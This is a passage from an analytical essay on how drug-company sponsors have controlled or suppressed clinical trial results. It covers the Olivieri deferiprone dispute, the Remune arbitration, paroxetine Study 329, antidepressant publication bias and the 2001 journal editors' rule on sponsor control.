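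Olivieri, Brittenham and Cameron reported that the link between deferiprone and the scarring was probable rather than definite, because LA-03 had no randomised comparison group and nobody had tested whether the scarring slowed when patients stopped the drug and resumed when they restarted it. They still advised regulators not to license deferiprone for treatment.

She was also about to present her findings at a conference in Malta in April. After more warnings from Apotex, she withdrew her summary on legal advice. She resubmitted it when she learned that Koren and an Apotex employee would present the same trials as evidence that the drug was safe and effective. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published her full paper in August 1998, more than two years after the first threat. Apotex had never consented to her disclosing either risk.

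### Her employers and the donation

Olivieri asked the Hospital for Sick Children, where she worked, for legal help. The hospital refused because she had not obtained its approval for her deal with Apotex, according to CAUT's *Investigators disclosure fuels ethics debate*. University officials admitted that Apotex was acting improperly, but they did little apart from Aberman's requests in 1996 that the company stop.

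The university had been negotiating with Apotex over a large donation since 1991. In spring 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The money would have helped build a biomedical research centre costing about $92 million. After newspapers reported the dispute that autumn, the two sides suspended the talks until the dispute was resolved and Apotex was "cleared of wrongdoing".

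Those terms gave the university a direct financial interest in the outcome of a dispute between its professor and her sponsor. When talks resumed in 1999, the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to Canada's prime minister at Apotex's request to oppose changes to drug patent rules that would hurt the company. He later apologised. The government went ahead with the changes, and Apotex withdrew from the agreement. In 2000, however, the university listed the company as having given a smaller amount, between $5 million and $10 million.

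None of this proves that the university abandoned Olivieri for money. Schafer presents the connection as speculation, and officials may have wanted to stay out of an unpleasant quarrel. But CAUT argued that administrators negotiating a large gift may find it hard to stay objective when the donor falls out with a researcher, and that seems right even if nobody consciously sacrifices the researcher for the gift. Rennie had wanted universities to defend researchers against sponsors, but that defense is harder to rely on when the university also hopes the sponsor will fund a building.

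### What the inquiries disagreed about

The dispute became public in August 1998, and the hospital commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba. Olivieri declined to take part after negotiations over the terms failed. In December Naimark concluded that she had not reported the liver risk to the ethics board promptly. The hospital asked its medical advisory committee to investigate her, and in January 1999 the hospital removed her as director of its blood disorders programme. Later that month Prichard brokered an agreement that restored her authority and promised her financial support if Apotex sued.

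CAUT reached nearly the opposite verdict in 2001, finding that Olivieri had met all her duties to report and that the hospital and university had failed to support her. The two inquiries differed partly because they disagreed about whether her patients were still in a trial in February 1997. Naimark held that Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship and that the trials continued until May 1997, in which case she had to tell the board about a new risk. CAUT held that the trials had ended in May 1996 and that the patients were receiving ordinary treatment under the emergency programme after that. On that view, her duty was to tell the patients, the regulator and the manufacturer, and she did.

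The documents support CAUT's reading. Apotex told the regulator that it had discontinued both trials, and the board stamped Olivieri's notices of termination on 1 August 1996. Naimark's reading had some basis, because the board's next chair believed that LA-03 was continuing and the board's records reflected this. Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002) also point out in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* that Naimark did not know about an important document, the October 1995 contract, and assumed that the LA-01 contract governed both trials. In a reply to CAUT, Naimark and his two co-authors wrote that they were "unable to confirm" that Olivieri had needed no board approval under the emergency programme. The supplement treats this almost as a concession, but it is weaker than one.

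Naimark had also relied on testimony from Koren. Koren told Olivieri that he agreed with her about the first risk, while Apotex understood that he agreed with the company. In April 2000 the hospital and university disciplined Koren for sending anonymous letters that attacked Olivieri and three of her supporters. He had denied writing them until DNA evidence identified him.

Two weeks later the hospital referred its own allegations against Olivieri to the provincial regulator of doctors. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (2001) issued its decision that December, after consulting an independent panel of experts. It found that she had informed patients promptly and taken them off the drug in a timely way, and that no action against her was warranted. It also called her conduct "commendable". Schafer applies that word to her conduct in general, but in the passage that Thompson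 and colleagues quote, the College was praising her advice that patients have liver biopsies, which the hospital had suggested were unnecessary. The university dismissed the same allegations in January 2002.

The College's verdict carries more weight than either inquiry's, because neither Olivieri's hospital nor her supporters had chosen the judges. But the College was assessing Olivieri's care of her patients and did not have to decide whether deferiprone was a good drug.

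### Whether she was right about the drug

The evidence mostly supports Olivieri on the first risk. In December 1996 a separate group in England reported that long-term deferiprone alone kept body iron at a safe level in only a minority of its patients, which is almost exactly what Apotex had forbidden her to say. The LA-01 trial could have provided better evidence because it compared the two drugs directly, but Apotex closed the site that had 59 of the trial's 66 patients, and the other seven, in Montreal, were far too few for a useful comparison.

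The liver finding is much less certain. Her 1998 paper drew on repeated biopsies from only 14 deferiprone patients, in whom the median time to progression of fibrosis was 3.2 years. In 2002 Ian Wanless and colleagues examined a much larger set of 112 biopsies and did not find that scarring progressed during treatment. Many thalassaemia patients also have excess iron or hepatitis C from transfusions, both of which scar the liver. Cameron had considered and rejected these explanations, but it is hard to separate their effects from the drug's in so few patients.

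Apotex can also point to deferiprone's later approvals. European regulators granted it a restricted licence in 1999, and by 2017 more than 60 countries had approved it, according to Apotex's *Canadian scientists honored for role in breakthrough drug* (2017). A doctor quoted there says deferiprone would have remained an "inaccessible orphan drug" without a determined developer. The approvals count against Olivieri's 1997 advice that regulators should not license the drug at all.

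But they don't show that the drug worked well for most patients. The FDA approved it in 2011 only for people in whom other chelators had failed, and stated that no controlled trial had shown a direct treatment benefit, as Schafer notes. Canada followed in 2015, again for patients whose current treatment was inadequate, according to ApoPharma (2015), a company of which Spino was then president. Olivieri has continued her criticism. In 2019 she and two colleagues published a review of patient records from another Toronto hospital, which had switched 41 patients to deferiprone between 2009 and 2015. They reported rising body iron and serious harm. She is not a disinterested author, and a review of old records can't rule out other differences between patients, but the result fits her original concern.

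Deferiprone therefore seems useful for some patients who have no better option, but inadequate for many others. Both sides of the 1996 dispute could claim some support from this.

### Whether she was entitled to warn

Olivieri told Srinivasan (2024), in *Nancy Olivieri*, that she disagreed with an ethics student who had said of the case that there are two sides to everything. The student had a point about the drug, but Olivieri has much the stronger argument about warning patients, and it doesn't depend on whether later studies proved her right.

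People who join a drug trial consent based on what the researchers have told them. If the researchers learn something that might change a patient's mind and don't disclose it, the patient has not really agreed to continue. CAUT held that an investigator therefore needs only a reasonable basis for believing there is a risk before she warns patients. If she had to wait for proof, her patients would keep taking the drug while she collected it, without knowing that they were helping to provide it.

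Apotex's best reply was that a mistaken warning can also hurt people, because a patient who stopped deferiprone and did not return to deferoxamine would have no protection from iron. That danger was a real reason to word a warning carefully and discuss the alternatives with each patient, but it did not require withholding the warning. The consent form could also have said that the company disagreed. Apotex, like Knoll, had too much at stake to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to warn patients. The ethics board, which had no product to sell, had already decided that it was.

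CAUT proposed a duty-to-warn exception, a contract term that overrides any confidentiality clause when an investigator finds a risk. Its model wording gives researchers "the right and the responsibility" to disclose concerns about a drug's safety or efficacy to participants, other doctors using it, ethics boards, regulators and other scientists. Including efficacy matters because Apotex could otherwise have argued that a drug that merely stops working is not a safety problem. CAUT also wanted ethics boards, or a university office acting for them, to read the contracts as well as the protocols. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that in March 2001 the University of Toronto and its hospitals announced a ban on clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results".

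The LA-03 contract shows why the exception has to be explicit. It contained no confidentiality clause, but Apotex still threatened Olivieri, and her lawyers took the threat seriously enough to slow her down. An express right to warn would have given them a clause to cite in response. It would not have stopped Apotex from ending the trials, so patients also need a guarantee of continued treatment or a safe way off the drug.

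No confidentiality term should bar a researcher from disclosing a risk to the people exposed to it. This exception is narrower than a right to publish. A sponsor could still review a journal article before publication, and could still protect its manufacturing methods, since patients don't need those to decide whether to keep taking a pill. But researchers must be able to warn patients without waiting for that review or for the sponsor to agree that the risk is real.

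## Remune: a right to publish without all of the data

Dong and Olivieri had their results but could not safely publish them. James Kahn of UCSF led a large trial of an HIV treatment called Remune. According to his university, he had a right to publish, but the sponsor, a small Californian company called the Immune Response Corporation, withheld part of the data. It offered Kahn's team the rest if they would add an analysis it wanted and let the company approve their papers. They refused and published what they had in JAMA in November 2000. The company took Kahn and the university to arbitration and demanded $7 million to $10 million.

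### A trial overtaken by better drugs

Remune consists of killed HIV without its outer envelope. Jonas Salk, who developed the first injected polio vaccine, proposed it as a treatment for people who already had the virus, hoping it would prompt their immune systems to fight back. UCSF (2000) describes a trial that began in 1996, with 2,527 patients at 77 US medical centres. Half got Remune and half a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Most were also taking standard HIV drugs. The primary outcome was progression of the disease or death. The team also measured body weight, *viral load* (the amount of HIV in the blood) and CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

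Kahn chaired the study, and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard was its statistician. An independent board of experts reviewed the results at set points during the trial and could recommend stopping if there was no reason to continue. In May 1999, after the second of three planned reviews, the board found no clinical benefit and thought a few more months were unlikely to reveal one. The study's leaders agreed and stopped the trial five months early. *Immune Response Corporation tried to block report on failure of Remune* (Gottlieb, 2000) reports that the same number of patients had got worse after two years on Remune as on the placebo.

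This may not have proved Remune useless. James argued in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study* that the result was inconclusive. The trial's designers had expected 6% of patients a year to develop AIDS or die, but then much better HIV drugs arrived and the rate fell to 0.73%. The designers widened the primary outcome to include other HIV-related illnesses, but the trial still had few events to compare.

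Shareholders who sued the company claimed that 106 patients had progressed or died (*In Re Immune Response Securities Litigation*, Jones, 2005). This is not a finding, because the federal judge had to assume that the shareholders' claims were true in order to decide whether the case could go ahead. If 53 of those patients were in each group, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of about 0.7 to 1.5. Remune therefore probably didn't halve the risk, but it could have reduced it by, say, a fifth. Kahn's paper reported only that the trial had "failed to demonstrate" a benefit, which is a weaker claim than that the treatment doesn't work.

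### The company withholds the final data

According to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), the company told the researchers in January 2000 that it would not give them the final dataset and that its own hired consultant would do the analysis. The protocol had assigned the analysis to the study team. When the researchers objected, the company offered them the data in return for a veto over publication. In effect, it was asking for a consent clause nearly four years after the trial had begun. Kahn told the Harvard student newspaper that this was clearly a way to delay publication (Kofol, *AIDS Team Publishes Article Despite Lawsuit*, 2000).

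The researchers could still write a paper because they had the data from the board's last review. They estimated that these data included 95% of the confirmed cases of progression that the final database would contain. They lacked the results of the patients' last visits, which could have shown more about side effects and how patients fared on different combinations of HIV drugs.

They sent the company a draft on 4 July 2000. It replied on 8 August, and they sent back a revision on 23 August that incorporated some of its comments. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication, although the judge's order dates the filing to 31 October, the day the company announced it. The company argued that the results were confidential under two agreements covering the trial, and that all the investigators should be able to review and agree on a manuscript before publication. The University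 of California replied that the agreements gave it the right to publish, and filed a counterclaim for the missing data. UCSF backed its researcher, although it had told Dong in 1995 that it would not defend her.

Some investigators had a grievance. John Turner, who had enrolled more patients than anyone else, complained that he had not seen the manuscript before the authors submitted it. But Kahn said the company had refused his many requests for a list of the investigators and their addresses. If so, the company had largely caused the omission it was objecting to. Kahn could presumably have reached Turner, who had worked with the authors before, but thought it unfair to consult only the colleagues he knew. In any case, requiring investigators at all 77 centres to agree on a manuscript would give each of them a veto, including any who sided with the sponsor.

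Rennie told Gottlieb that JAMA published Kahn's paper to counter publication bias in favour of sponsors' products. Five years earlier, a legal threat had stopped the journal from publishing Dong's paper.

### The 250 patients

The company's main complaint was that the paper left out the company's own analysis of about 250 patients. These patients gave blood every 12 weeks, while the others gave it every 24. The company reported that those on Remune had significantly lower viral loads than those on placebo at weeks 36, 48, 60, 84, 96 and 120. It believed this was important evidence that Remune affected the virus, even though the trial had found no effect on patients' health.

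The finding also mattered commercially. When the trial began, the FDA would approve Remune only if it slowed progression to AIDS or death. But Seachrist, who covered the trial for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that in April 1999 the company's larger partner, Agouron, persuaded the agency to accept a study of viral load. A drug that lowered viral load could now reach the market before anyone had shown that it kept patients healthier.

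The company had chosen these 250 patients at random when the trial began, which made the subgroup more credible than most, but it chose the method of comparison after seeing the results. It compared the groups at separate visits and drew attention to the visits where Remune did better. Lagakos used the method planned for the main trial, which averaged each group's viral load over all the visits, and found no significant difference among the same patients.

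Choosing a comparison after the trial makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single planned comparison still has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by the usual standard. If someone afterwards divides the same patients into 20 subgroups, by age, sex, weight and so on, and tests each one, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If the company then publishes only that subgroup, readers can't tell the fluke from a real effect. Choosing among visits creates the same problem. Blood tests every 12 weeks for 120 weeks allow ten comparisons after treatment starts, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, on the same assumption.

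The company's six significant visits may not have been much stronger evidence than one, because the visits weren't independent. If they had been, chance alone would produce six or more significant results out of ten in fewer than one in 300,000 trials. But the same people came back each time, and a patient with little virus at week 36 probably had little at week 48 too. If the Remune group happened to include more people who were doing well on their other drugs, it could look better at visit after visit.

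It is also hard to explain why the effect didn't show up in the trial as a whole. Turner suggested that blood tests every 24 weeks were too infrequent to detect it, especially as patients kept switching drugs. But weeks 48, 96 and 120 are multiples of 24, so everyone in the trial was due for a blood test at three of the company's six visits. A real effect should have been easier to see in 2,500 people than in 250. The comparison may have been incomplete, though. In July 1999 the company told the US financial regulator that many blood samples had not yet been tested for the virus.

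Kahn's team included these patients in the paper. They reported the patients' viral loads by the planned method and, as Gottlieb noted, also reported that those on Remune had a stronger immune response. It might have been better to print the company's analysis as well, clearly labeled as unplanned, so that readers could judge it for themselves. But the company also wanted the power to approve the paper, which would have been a lot to concede for an extra table.

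Later evidence mostly favours Kahn. In July 2001 Agouron ended its collaboration, saying there was no convincing evidence that Remune "helps patients". The review *Can immunotherapy be useful as a "functional cure" for infection with Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1?* describes early trials that seemed promising but had no placebo group. It also describes a later placebo-controlled trial in which Remune, given with another vaccine, made no difference to how the virus rebounded when patients stopped their drugs. Those patients had started treatment soon after infection, so the later trial doesn't directly test the claim about the 250 patients.

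### What the company could say in the meantime

While the researchers waited for the final data, the company was free to publicise its own analysis. In its press release of 17 May 1999, it admitted that the trial had found no clinical difference but highlighted the subgroup of 250 patients. Its chief executive, Dennis Carlo, called the result "a major step forward". The company's shares fell 36%. In November the company presented the subgroup at a meeting in London, as Welch reported for BioWorld. The researchers' account of the whole trial did not appear until a year later.

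Those months were valuable to a company with one drug in late-stage testing. In August 2000, about five weeks after Kahn sent the company his draft, it raised $15 million by selling new shares. When the dispute and the paper became public, its shares fell 23% in a day, reducing its market value by $39.4 million, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. The following April, the company announced that a European journal would publish the subgroup results in a paper with Turner as principal author. The shares rose 58% that day, Coghill reported.

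The delay may also have misled other researchers. In May 2000 the company and Agouron announced that a publicly funded research network would run a trial to test whether Remune helped HIV drugs suppress the virus for longer. A sub-study of 435 patients within Kahn's trial had already looked at much the same question and found no effect. The shareholders alleged that the new trial's designers did not see this result until after they had begun to enrol patients. The designers suspended enrolment in June. The company said then that the network was reviewing changes to the protocol, but later acknowledged in its share prospectus that the network had closed the trial because, as designed, it was unlikely to find a significant effect.

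### How the claim ended

The company withdrew its demand for money in September 2001, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). By then the paper had been in print for ten months. The arbitration was private, according to *Scientific secrecy and 'spin'* (2005), so little else about the outcome is public, and other universities learned almost nothing about whether a confidentiality clause could override a right to publish. A court ruling, like the one Rennie had wanted UCSF to seek in Dong's case, would have been public.

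In 2006 the company agreed to pay nearly $10 million to settle the shareholders' suit and a related one (Greenspan, 2006, *Immune Response Settles Shareholder Suits*). That was about the most the company had demanded from Kahn and the university.

### The right to publish and access to the data

A right to publish prevents the sponsor from blocking a paper, but it doesn't guarantee researchers the data they need to write one. Kahn's team could use their right only because they already had the interim data. If the company had kept all the data from the start, as many sponsors do, the team would have had almost nothing to report.

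Withholding even a small part of the data gave the company an advantage. It called the paper incomplete, which was true only because it had withheld the rest of the data. Outsiders also couldn't check the estimate that the team had 95% of the cases, since that would have required the full database. The missing 5% probably wouldn't have changed the main result, because the cases were split so evenly. In a trial with a closer result, however, the missing data could have determined the outcome, and only the sponsor would have known which way.

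Authors can also have evidence they aren't allowed to show, so readers have to take the conclusions partly on trust. AI evaluations have the same problem when a developer redacts the evidence behind them.

A contract that lets investigators publish should therefore also say who receives the full dataset and by what date, and it should bar the sponsor from adding conditions later. Even these terms may not be enough, since the Remune protocol assigned the analysis to the study team and the company still kept the data. It would be safer if a statistician outside the company received a copy of the data throughout the trial, because a sponsor that disliked the results could not then withhold the data just by not sending it.

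## Paroxetine and other antidepressants: what unpublished trials did to the evidence

Dong, Olivieri and Kahn each wanted to tell people what they had found and could object when a company got in the way. In other trials, the company never publishes the results and nobody outside it tries to, so no dispute arises. A contract that protects the investigator's right to publish doesn't help in those cases. Antidepressants are probably the best-documented example, and the most notorious is paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain.

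### Study 329

The FDA had approved paroxetine only for adults, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and many prescribed paroxetine to children. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* in a 2004 lawsuit against GSK estimated that young people received about 2.1 million US prescriptions for the drug in 2002. Nearly 900,000 of those were for depression and other mood disorders, and they brought in about $55 million.

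SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, began Study 329 in 1994. The trial enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 centres in the United States and Canada. They took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol named two primary outcomes, both using the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. The designers wanted to be able to detect a 4-point difference between drug and placebo, which they thought was enough to matter to a patient.

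Paroxetine did not beat placebo on either primary outcome. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the company's data and found that depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily produce differences that small.

Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors nonetheless reported in July 2001, in a leading journal of child psychiatry, that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. Their case depended on other outcomes, and Le Noury and colleagues found that the only significant results came from four measures that the protocol did not mention. According to the company's internal report, these measures were in an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Choosing them that early would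 make the results more credible, but Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never received any.

The internal report compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 measures, using two ways of handling missing data. These 112 comparisons made chance findings even more likely than in the Remune subgroup analysis. The protocol guarded against this by requiring the statisticians to test first for any difference among the three groups, and to compare pairs of groups only if they found one. The published paper reported only the paired comparisons.

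New York's lawyers described the trial more favorably, as a "mixed picture" in which paroxetine beat placebo on three of five secondary measures. The accounts probably differ because they use different lists of measures, since the company changed its secondary outcomes both before and after it learned which patients had received which treatment.

The paper's account of harms was also hard to interpret. It reported five serious cases of "emotional lability" among the 93 patients on paroxetine and one in the placebo group. The company used that term for suicidal thoughts and acts as well as for mood swings and crying, so a busy doctor might not have realised what it covered.

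### The trials that did not reach a journal

GSK had two more placebo-controlled trials in depressed children and adolescents. Study 377 found no significant difference between paroxetine and placebo on any measure. In Study 701, patients on placebo did better than those on paroxetine on the primary outcome. GSK's management approved the final report of Study 701 on 31 July 2001, the same month Keller's paper appeared. Three years later, neither trial had appeared in a journal. A doctor who searched the journals would have found one placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in depressed adolescents, with a favourable conclusion, although GSK had run three and paroxetine had failed on the primary outcomes of all of them.

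An internal memo suggests that this was deliberate. CMAJ (2004), a Canadian medical journal, obtained the 1998 memo, in which SmithKline Beecham's medical affairs staff discussed what to do about Studies 329 and 377. They thought the results were too weak to win approval for use in adolescents, and advised the company to "manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial damage. They planned to publish the positive data from Study 329. They wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. A GSK spokeswoman replied that the memo "draws an inappropriate conclusion" and was inconsistent with the facts. The memo doesn't prove that senior managers adopted the plan, but the company's later conduct fits it closely.

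The staff evidently thought that regulators, who would see all the trials, would reject evidence that could still be published in a journal. They were right about the regulators. GSK gave the FDA the reports of all three trials in 2002, when it sought approval for paroxetine to treat obsessive compulsive disorder in children, and later sent them to other countries' agencies. In June 2003 the British regulator advised doctors not to use paroxetine for depression in anyone under 18. It estimated that self-harm and potentially suicidal behaviour were 1.5 to 3.2 times as common on the drug as on placebo. The FDA made a similar recommendation that month. It later cautioned, fairly, that a trial that fails to show a benefit is not definitive evidence that a drug doesn't work. But a doctor weighing a possible risk of suicide needs some evidence of benefit, and GSK itself told regulators that the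 three trials did not provide strong evidence.

### New York sues for fraud

Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK on 2 June 2004. US law did not yet require companies to publish trial results, so Spitzer used a state law against repeated fraud in business. He argued that GSK had promoted the favourable trial and concealed the others, so doctors could not properly judge the risks for their patients. The suit was the first to contend that suppressing negative trial results was illegal, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*.

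Much of the complaint concerned what GSK told doctors and its own sales representatives while the two trials went unpublished. A product manager sent Keller's article to all the Paxil sales representatives with a note that the drug showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescent depression. The company's letters answering doctors' questions in 2001 and 2003 left out Study 701. After the British warning, GSK wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show a benefit and that certain adverse events, including emotional lability, had been twice as common on the drug. The New York Attorney General alleged that GSK did not send American doctors the same information.

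GSK called the accusations unfounded. Its spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to health professionals and meetings. This was partly true, since GSK had presented information from Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999. But few doctors who missed the convention would have known to look for that information. By the complaint's estimate, non-psychiatrists, many of them family doctors and paediatricians, wrote a third of the prescriptions in question.

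The two sides settled on 26 August. GSK paid $2.5 million, less than 5% of what paroxetine had earned in a single year from young Americans with mood disorders. More importantly, GSK had to keep a public register of trial results for ten years, advertise it in journals and post results within 10 months after a drug first went on sale (Kondro, 2004, *New standard of disclosure set for clinical trials*). The register covered trials from 27 December 2000 onwards. GSK also had to include older trials if they were "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment", according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*.

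The lawsuit probably helped bring about the register, but it is hard to say how much. GSK posted its paediatric paroxetine results eight days after Spitzer sued and announced plans for a register eight days after that (American Medical News, 2004). The settlement then made that voluntary promise binding. Because the case settled, no court decided whether withholding the trials had been fraud, so other companies still didn't know whether they could lawfully do the same.

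The register did help outside researchers. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used it to assemble what they called a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials, published and unpublished.

### Correcting the 2001 paper

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a much larger set of US civil and criminal charges. The charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The article stayed in print without a warning to readers.

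In June 2013 a group of researchers who republish misreported trials asked GSK whether it would correct Study 329. GSK did not offer to, and said the paper reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. After negotiation, the company gave Le Noury's team remote access to about 77,000 pages of the original patient records, with names removed. The team followed the original protocol and concluded that paroxetine had been neither effective nor safe in the trial.

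These authors were not neutral either. One had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action. They also had to use their own judgement to classify many adverse events, using patient records for only 34% of participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*. Their exact count of suicidal events is therefore open to argument. Their main conclusions are more reliable, because regulators had reached similar conclusions in 2003 from the company's reports and GSK had approved the plan for the reanalysis before it began.

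Keller stood by the original conclusions, according to *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2015). Some critics also alleged that the 2001 paper was ghostwritten. *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) made that case from litigation documents. Keller and his co-authors have denied it.

The journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit the following March on the narrow ground that the lawyer had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good. The journal's review was still open then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge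 tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The article has gone 25 years without a retraction, and the company's 2004 register did far more to inform doctors than the journal did.

### Counting the trials that nobody published

A single scandal doesn't show how much publication bias distorts medicine as a whole. Measuring the bias requires a *complete denominator*, a count of all trials conducted, published or not, and unpublished trials are hard to find. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the bias the "file drawer problem" in 1979, as Sparks explains in *Prying Open the File Drawer* (2009).

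Rosenthal later helped to measure the problem in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), which compared published trials with those in FDA reviews. Erick Turner, a former medical reviewer at the agency, knew what its files held. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and must say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies, it must report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data so that the FDA's statisticians can check them. It therefore can't easily leave a failed trial out of its submission or switch to a more flattering outcome.

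The team collected FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved for adults between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs they relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. They found 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients, then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they could not find one. Here is what had happened to the 74:

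| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journal articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain only part of this gap, because the FDA judged only 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) positive. The rest comes from 11 trials whose papers emphasised a favourable result that was not the primary outcome. Nine of those papers omitted the disappointing primary result. Study 329 showed a similar pattern but was not in the sample, which covered only adults.

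Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked in the journals than in the FDA's data. They used an *effect size*, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If the standard deviation is 8 points on the Hamilton scale, as it was in a check midway through Study 329, the average benefit was about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and about 3.3 in the journals.

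That difference could change whether a drug seems worth its side effects. It also leads researchers to plan new trials that are too small. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who assumed 0.41 when the truth was 0.31 would enrol only about 57% of the patients required.

Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the team combined all its FDA trials, so the study does not show that antidepressants are useless. The team could not tell who was responsible for the missing papers, since companies and authors might not have submitted them, or editors might have rejected them. The team also left out articles that combined several trials, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. Editors' preferences could explain many of the missing papers, but they are a weaker explanation for the 11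 misleading papers, because authors choose which results to put first.

Even the FDA's files gave the team no information about trials that companies ran after approval, and the study did not look at safety. A complete file also helps doctors only if they can read it. In 2002, for example, the FDA had all three paediatric paroxetine trials, but doctors still had only the article.

### Newer antidepressants

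Reporting was more accurate for newer antidepressants. A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half the trials were positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also reported 7 of the other 15 accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and the remaining two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look positive. Journal publication inflated the average effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs. The inflation fell to about zero when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved.

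The progress was uneven. Five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone, and all eight badly reported trials were of either vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. For the two newest drugs, the journal articles matched the FDA's files. Because there were only four drugs, the progress could reflect the habits of a few companies more than a change across the industry.

New rules on registering trials and reporting results probably helped, although Turner and colleagues point out that lawsuits and publicity might have improved antidepressant reporting anyway. The problem may persist. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy reported that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had presented a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative (*The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*).

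### Whether companies simply test better drugs

A review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 48 studies and found that industry-sponsored research was more likely than other research to report that a treatment worked and to conclude in its favour, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017. Their version, the largest synthesis on the subject, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

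More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results usually favoured the sponsor's product, in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with both industry and other funding. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, though, because successful trials probably attract more citations than failed ones.

Companies can reasonably reply that large trials are expensive, so it makes sense to fund one only when earlier work suggests the drug will succeed. Universities and public funders may be more willing to test drugs that are less likely to work. Sponsored trials could then have better results on average even if companies published every trial. Comparisons between sponsored and independent trials can't easily rule this out, because the two groups may be testing different drugs, or the same drug against different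 alternatives.

Better drugs can't explain why the share of positive antidepressant trials rose from 51% in the FDA's files to 94% in the journals. Turner's team compared two accounts of the same company trials, so the drugs were equally promising in both. These drugs were also promising enough to win approval, and about half their trials still failed to produce a clearly positive result.

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case, however. Their benefit over placebo is modest, so even a useful drug will fail in many trials, leaving its maker with more results to hide. Similar comparisons also found bias for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs, but less of it, so 32% is probably too high an estimate of the inflation in medicine generally.

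## The 2001 medical journal rule against sponsor control

In September 2001, two months after Keller's paper on Study 329 appeared, the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish trials whose sponsors had too much control over the results. The journals included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. In a joint editorial for the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the editors cited the Synthroid and Remune disputes as recent examples and said they suspected that many more cases went unreported.

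### What the editors demanded

The editors said they would not review or publish a study if its terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. A consent clause like Dong's clearly violates that rule. The Remune trial is a harder case, because the company withheld only part of the data.

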